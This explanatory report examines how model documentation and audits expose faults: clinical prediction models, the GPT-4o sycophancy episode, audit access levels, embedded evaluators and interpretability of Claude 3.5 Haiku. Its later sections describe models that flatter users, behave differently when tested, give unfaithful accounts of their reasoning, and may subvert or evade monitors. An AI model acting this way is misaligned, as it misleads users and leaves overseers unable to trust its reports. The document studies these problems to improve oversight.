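| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
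| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on patients from the hospitals it was trained on and, broadly, the worse it performed on patients from Indiana. This is a causal explanation, but it is less precise than it looks, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error there are wide. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser than the others, because they counted a case as positive even if a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. In two of the study's five comparisons on the original data, the drop in performance at an outside hospital was not statistically significant.

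Better reporting would have revealed the fault, but not its cause. The pooled network scored 0.931 overall but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. A model card that listed each hospital's score separately would have shown this gap, which strongly suggests that the network raised its overall score by telling the hospitals apart. Results from Indiana would have been a second warning.

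A reader could not have learned from either result which features of the images identified the hospital, and the researchers themselves missed some of them. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards with 100% accuracy. The team had to go through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Before that, they could not have documented these differences.

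Testing at more hospitals can also miss a flaw. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would score well at every hospital that uses tubes but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues raise this as a danger with such networks, and it resembles the asthma problem.

Knowing what a network may rely on can help developers improve it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a training method that stops a network from using the direction in which the X-ray passed through the patient. The resulting model did better than an ordinary model on images from an outside hospital.

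### The Epic sepsis model and its outside tests

In the sepsis case, outsiders found the fault by measuring the model's performance again, without needing to look inside it. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model's fact sheet listed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

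Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of other patients. About 66 in every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model would have caught 22 of those 66, missed 44 and raised about 159 false alarms.

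Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic was not wrong in its analysis but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. The Michigan team also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, which matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may be accurate but adds little to what they already know.

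Most of this could have fitted on the fact sheet. A buyer needed to know how Epic defined sepsis, whether the AUC included scores from after treatment had begun, and how results varied between hospitals. A list of inputs would also have drawn attention to the antibiotics. The model was a form of logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds to explain, but even a hospital with every weight would have had to test it on its own patients to learn how many cases the model would miss.

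*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside studies, from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic's best figure, so 0.63 isn't the model's accuracy everywhere either.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. This time the results supported the developer's figures. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the study found 0.82 to 0.92. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The paper cites a video meeting with Epic as its source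 for the company's figures on the new version.

The agreement may be closer partly because the definitions now match. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. The four-system study also used Sepsis-3. That study may slightly overstate the model's performance, because alerts could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, although sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

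Hospitals need to know much more than whether a model's AUC is good. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert didn't have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. At Michigan it was 0.82 when the researchers judged each hospital visit as a whole, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against relying on scores.

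In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to choose whom to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it actually predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and did so accurately.

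The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. If *R* is the risk score and *H* is a measure of illness, an unbiased score in the sense they chose would satisfy

$$E[H \mid R, \text{White}] = E[H \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

so that patients with the same score were equally ill on average. They were not. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

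The prediction target explains most of this, because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients as a result of unequal access to care. In a simplified model, a patient's cost is $C = sH$, where *s* is the spending per illness and *H* is the number of illnesses. Two patients with the same predicted cost then each have $H = C/s$ illnesses. If *s* is a fifth lower for one of them, that patient has 25% more illnesses at the same score, close to the 26% gap in the study. The averages for the whole sample show a similar pattern. Black patients cost 12% more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) but had 58% more chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20).

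Here the missing explanation was a process explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, and data on the patients' later health. They note that outside researchers without such data can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. They didn't need to know how the algorithm combined its inputs, since any accurate predictor of cost would have had much the same problem.

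A model card with error rates by race might have looked reassuring, because the natural error to report is the difference between predicted and actual cost. The most useful statement in the card would have been that the score predicts next year's spending, but even that might not have been enough. Predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, so some buyers presumably knew about it and saw nothing wrong. To see the problem, a reader also had to know that spending was unequal and connect that to the score. Measuring the size of the gap required health records, which model cards don't contain.

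Knowing the cause pointed directly to a remedy. HealthExec reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. Using more data or predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most recent of the five cases involves a chatbot, and nearly everything known about its cause comes from the developer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on the company's user forum, quotes OpenAI as saying that the update was meant to make the default personality feel more "intuitive and effective". The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.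 OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a pre-release review that included automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results were generally positive and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. None of the tests behind OpenAI's release decisions measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for the model explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

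A longer user trial might not have helped. People like being flattered, so a trial that measures whether they like a model's answers can count flattery in the model's favor when it should count as a fault.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

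An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

which means when *w* is more than a third. Two changes that each raised *w* from 0 to 0.2 would pass separate tests, but together they would raise it to 0.4 and tip the model towards flattery. OpenAI does test many training changes separately before it combines them.

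The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, written within days of the rollback, and does not report an experiment in which it removed the new signal and retrained the model. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement, in which the problem is attributed to too much focus on short-term feedback. The two accounts are compatible, but outsiders can't test either without access to the training process.

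OpenAI admits that its release notes contained too little information about the changes. Longer notes that only reported every result would have made the update look better. It could have been useful to disclose that users' ratings now affected training and that testers were uneasy, because either fact would have given outsiders a reason to check for flattery. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could then have looked for it by describing a bad plan and asking for an opinion.

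### What fuller documents could have changed

The five faults differ in how far better performance reporting would have gone towards exposing them, and in what it took to explain them.

| Case | Would broader test results have exposed the fault? | What explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | Probably not, if other hospitals gave asthmatic patients the same care | A readable rule, together with knowledge of how doctors treated asthma |
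| Chest X-rays | Yes, with results for each hospital | Experiments that varied pneumonia rates in the training data |
| Epic sepsis model | Yes, with a clinical definition and scores from before treatment | Differences in definition and timing, and possibly the antibiotic input |
| Health costs | Only if the tests measured illness | The choice of cost as the prediction target |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, with a test for sycophancy | Probably the mix of reward signals, on OpenAI's account |

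Documenting a design choice explains the most in the health-cost case, where one true sentence about what the model was trained to predict gives the core of the explanation. Epic's buyers mainly needed honest detail about a reported figure. For the pneumonia and X-ray models, developers could not have documented the crucial fact until someone had investigated what the models relied on.

These cases don't show how often such faults occur. People write about them because something went wrong, and there is no comparable literature on models that held up under equally close investigation. Even in health care, where four of the five cases arose, the evidence is thin. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, an American evidence review, narrowed 11,500 search results to 58 relevant studies, 41 of which dealt only with ways to reduce disparities. To estimate a rate, researchers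 would have to pick models at random from those in use and examine each one equally closely.

Selection probably also favors stories with a single, easily described cause, such as asthma, a metal token or a thumbs-up button. A fault that arose from thousands of small influences would be harder to find and much less likely to become well known. The cases may therefore make tracing a model's failure to one cause look easier than it usually is. They are also weak evidence about harm. No hospital sent asthmatic patients home on the advice of the 1990s networks, the X-ray network was part of a simulated screening exercise, and the 2026 study of Epic's model wasn't designed to measure whether its alerts affected how many patients died.

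## What auditors can learn from documents, queries and internal access

The investigators who traced these faults used different evidence. The Michigan team needed only the sepsis model's scores and the hospital's own records, while Obermeyer and colleagues also had to know what the health-cost algorithm predicted. An auditor, someone who checks a system against set criteria, has to decide how much access they need to settle a particular claim.

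Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that picks patients for extra nursing care, and tells buyers that "the model does not use a patient's race". This could mean that the model has no input for race. It could mean that changing only the race on a patient's record would never change the score, which is a causal claim in Woodward's sense. Or it could mean that the model never scores patients using race inferred from other details, such as postcode and language. The third claim is the hardest to check, and buyers may well care about it most.

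### Four sources of evidence on one claim

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several types of access. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets the auditor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer made and deployed the model, such as code, training data and internal test results. The paper counts a model card as a limited form of outside-the-box access, but the table in this report lists published documents separately because anyone can read them.

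| Evidence | Could confirm | Could refute the claim if | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Only that the developer makes the claim | They list race as an input | Whether the list is complete; whether other inputs stand in for race |
| Black-box queries | That changing the race field never matters, if the auditor can try every input | Changing only race changes the score | Untested records; inference from other details |
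| White-box inspection | That a simple model gives the race field no weight | Altering the model's internal record of race changes the score | In a large network, anything the tools fail to find |
| Private information | That no code passes the race field to the model | Code or design records show the developer using race | Whether the trained model infers race |

If a model's documentation lists race as an input, that is good evidence against a claim that the model ignores race, because a company has little reason to list an input the model doesn't use. Error rates by race are much harder to interpret. A developer may have used race to equalise them, and a model that ignores race can still have unequal rates because of what the developer chose to predict, as in the health-cost algorithm.

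**Queries.** To test a claim that race doesn't affect a model's scores, an auditor with black-box access can copy a patient's record, change only the race and compare the two scores. If they differ, the claim is false, whatever the mechanism. (If the model's output varies from run to run, the auditor has to repeat each query and compare averages.) If they match, the auditor has learned only about that record. Suppose the scores match for 3,000 randomly chosen records. If race affected the scores of 0.1% of patients, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%, at least among patients like those sampled. In a health system with a million patients, race could still affect the scores of nearly 1,000 people.

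If the model has no race field, an auditor can't change a patient's race to see whether the score changes. She could change the postcode, but postcodes also carry information about income and distance from the hospital, so a different score wouldn't show that the model was responding to race. Asking a chatbot whether it considered race wouldn't reliably show this either. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions.

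An auditor with internal access to a model that adds up weighted features can read the weights directly. A weight of zero on race shows that the model doesn't use that field, and the weight on postcode shows how much postcode counts. A large network has no single weight to look up. Casper and colleagues describe what an auditor might do instead, using the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against pandering than sample conversations would be.

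The same approach would work for race, but the classifier may fail because it is too weak, and even if it succeeds, the information may be present without affecting the score. To show that the model uses the information, the auditor has to alter the internal activity that the classifier reads and see whether the score changes. Casper and colleagues describe these tools as imperfect and still under development.

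A company's private code can reveal uses of race that happen outside the model and don't appear in its weights, such as a later step that applies a different threshold to each group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example of what a design record can reveal. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked the company to justify it much earlier.

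Because of underspecification, design records aren't enough to determine how the finished model behaves. An auditor might read every line of the hospital model's training code and still not know whether this particular copy had learned to use postcode as a stand-in for race.

### How much access an audit should require

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access. Their paper agrees with Casper and colleagues' paper on more than the latter's seemingly opposing title suggests.

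Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. They argue that only the trained model gives conclusive evidence about the system that people will use. For instance, when the social media company X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of the posts shown to a user come from accounts the user follows, but they could not work out exactly how the system would behave. Access to the weights doesn't have this limitation. Cen and Alur call it strictly stronger than black-box access, since an auditor who has the weights can also run any query.

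Cen and Alur argue for queries largely on practical grounds. Queries reveal no code or private data, and auditors can test imaginary patients before a hospital installs the model. The same test works on every company's product, even after a company redesigns its model. A regulator with 50 hospital models to check could run the same 3,000 pairs of records through all of them. Cen and Alur contrast querying a model with auditing a panel of human recruiters, who could misreport how they would decide.

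Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. A language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a company may later deploy another version or change the settings. They partly concede this by including among their open problems how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

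Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can't try every possible input, so what she learns from queries depends on which ones she thinks to try. Queries also don't let her study a system's parts separately, so she can't tell, for example, whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter after it. Queries also give a developer little help in fixing problems. If the company learns only that certain records fail, it can retrain the model on those records without removing the cause.

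People usually object to deeper access because secrets may leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. But they acknowledge that designing remote access that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

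Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they note that intent matters to blame in much of American law. They also accept that internal access may be better for working out how to fix a fault. But they disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much access a routine audit should require. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, and that audits tailored to each system won't scale. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever more scrutiny is needed.

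Whether queries are enough depends on the claim being audited. Queries can directly measure how often a model selects Black and White patients, because that is a fact about its outputs. The claim "the model does not use a patient's race" concerns what those outputs depend on. If the model has a race field, queries are the quickest way to disprove this claim, but they are a poor way to prove it if the model also reads postcodes and doctors' notes, which can indicate race. Casper and colleagues therefore have the better argument on this claim.

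### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur also offer a way to decide how much evidence is enough. They treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a model *f* meets a requirement *g*, and call the model compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. One of their examples limits the gap between the rates at which a model selects people from two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$:

$$g(f) = |\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_2]\,| - \eta$$

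Here f(x) is 1 if the model selects patient *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the largest gap that the rule allows.

Suppose η is 5 percentage points. An auditor runs the records of 400 Black and 400 White patients through the hospital model, which selects 80 of the Black patients (20%) and 112 of the White patients (28%). The gap is 8 points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary between samples of this size, is

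$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{400} + \frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{400}} \approx 0.030$$

If the auditor presumes that the model complies, it passes, because she lacks the strong evidence she needs that the true gap is above 5 points. The measured gap is 3 points over the limit, which is only one standard error. To keep the risk of wrongly accusing a compliant company to 5%, she would need a measured gap of about 10 points, which is about 1.64 standard errors over the limit.

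Suppose instead that the auditor presumes the model breaks the rule and asks the company to prove otherwise. With this much data, the model would pass only if the measured gap were practically zero, so it fails. The two audits use the same evidence and differ only in who has the burden of proof.

More data narrows the range of inconclusive results. With 4,000 patients in each group, a measured gap above about 6.6 points would establish a breach, and one below about 3.4 points would establish compliance. The 8-point gap would then count as a breach whichever presumption the auditor chose. A company that benefits from a presumption of compliance therefore has a reason to hand over as few records as possible. Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's rules for hiring software, which call for "statistically significant" audits without specifying what the auditor should presume.

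Auditors also usually test more than one thing. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a fully compliant model, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

These numbers don't show whether the model uses race. The gap might arise because the White patients in the sample were sicker. To test the company's claim about the race field, the auditor could define *g* as the largest change in score from changing only race. One pair of records that differ only in race but get different scores would then prove a breach, but no sample could prove that the largest change is zero. The framework's main benefit is that it forces the auditor to write down the requirement, the presumption and the assumptions before collecting evidence. Cen and Alur acknowledge that it doesn't show how a company should correct a fault or whether the model was wrong in a particular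 patient's case.

### Proposals from January 2026

Two proposals published in January 2026 turn these arguments into graded levels of access for the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
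|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries and limited private information | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internal access, company records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
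| AAL-4 | Continuous; full access, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new forms of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two higher levels infeasible for now.

They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's risks, because a company usually runs many versions with different settings. If the hospital supplier customises its product for each buyer, an audit of the standard version may not apply to the one that a particular hospital installs. (A specialised hospital model would fall outside this proposal, which covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.)

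*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator who has full access to the weights for only a few days may learn little. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

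The two proposals use "black-box" differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next word, in the black-box access of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of exactly what the auditors could see.

What the public learns from an audit also depends on who controls publication. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to its unedited written reasoning and to a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results. Outside reviewers do sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and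 framing were flawed.

Short periods of internal access have also revealed faults. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported finding new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research.

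### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, both companies made voluntary commitments to go further and host "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic offered access comparable to an employee's, so that evaluators could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

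Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closer to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question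 them in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. METR published reviews of two other sections of the same report on 20 October and 5 November. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so the new reviews alone don't show what embedded access adds.

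OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including whether training encourages this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour.
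- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This covers both white-box and private evidence, which is much more than queries could provide but still less than an employee would have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that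 only two of the four firms seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat.

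Apollo's agreement shows how publication rules can limit what readers learn from deeper access. Its assessors can't publish something they heard from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Suppose an auditor worked under the same rule at the hospital supplier, and an engineer mentioned that the team had once adjusted scores by race. If the company refused to confirm this and the auditor found no record of it, the auditor couldn't publish it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

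## What studies of a model's internals add, and where they fail

An evaluator with full access to a language model's weights still sees only billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these numbers the steps a model takes to turn an input into an output. For some short prompts, they can now describe several of those steps and test the description.

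Much of what follows concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports findings about its internals, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

### Finding features, tracing them and testing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In most layers, attention moves information between tokens, and a large set of neurons processes the information at each token. Researchers can record how active each neuron is, but a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons.

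Ameisen and colleagues therefore look for more meaningful units, which they call features. They train a second network, a transcoder, to copy what the model's neurons do. It has far more units than the model has neurons, but only a few may be active at once. If $y^\ell$ is the neurons' real output at layer ℓ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's copy, training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty for active features})$$

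The first term favours accurate copying, the second favours using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active on an average token. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

The next step is to trace how the active features affect each other on one particular prompt. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

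$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the paths between them. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, so researchers can start from the output and work backwards. To make the sums this simple, they hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the model actually used. They also add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the transcoder's copy and the real model.

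Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the less important nodes and connections. What remains typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the main routes from prompt to output.

Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence, or it might infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. The graph showed a route through Texas features alongside a direct one from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced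 the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing the features is an intervention in Woodward's sense, on a part inside the model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Haiku gets to 95 by parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 that lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, using features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 that lead to a feature for that pair of digits, and then to one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate is 95.

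The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and that total is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. If *h* is the total input, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model first needs features for particular combinations.

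Interventions largely supported the graph's account of which route matters for which part of the answer, but the graph didn't predict every digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The estimate of size was mostly unaffected. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

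The same table entry was also active in texts that contain no sum. For example, Haiku predicts the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in about 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, which again requires adding a 9 and a 6. Replacing the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Someone testing the model only on arithmetic would have had little reason to look for a connection with journal dates.

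Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the reply omits the estimate of size and includes a carrying step that doesn't appear in the graph. The graph covers only part of the computation, so a carrying step could still occur elsewhere.

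A perfect test score couldn't show how the model works either, because a stored table of answers would earn the same score, as it would for addition on a clock face.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the model's account of how it does arithmetic differs from the method it uses. The model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn to do arithmetic through training that adjusts its weights, so the two need not match.

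An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and faithfulness can vary within one model. When Anthropic's researchers set a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the internal features matched the written steps. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to produce the steps. All three can look like ordinary working on the page, which is a problem for system cards that rely on a model's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions.

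### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even there they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says that understanding how the model handles a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

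The transcoder is an imperfect copy, with a reconstruction error of about 22% for Haiku. In a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with the transcoder's features and let the copy run by itself. They tested it only on prompts that the original model completed correctly but without great confidence, and it chose the same next token as the original on half of them. An attribution graph's outputs always match the original's because error nodes add back what the transcoder misses, so the match isn't evidence that the steps in the graph are right.

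Holding attention fixed also hides how the model chooses some of its answers. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the text of option B. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on which parts of the text the model attended to. Many benchmarks in model documentation use multiple-choice questions, so this gap affects scores that a reader might want explained.

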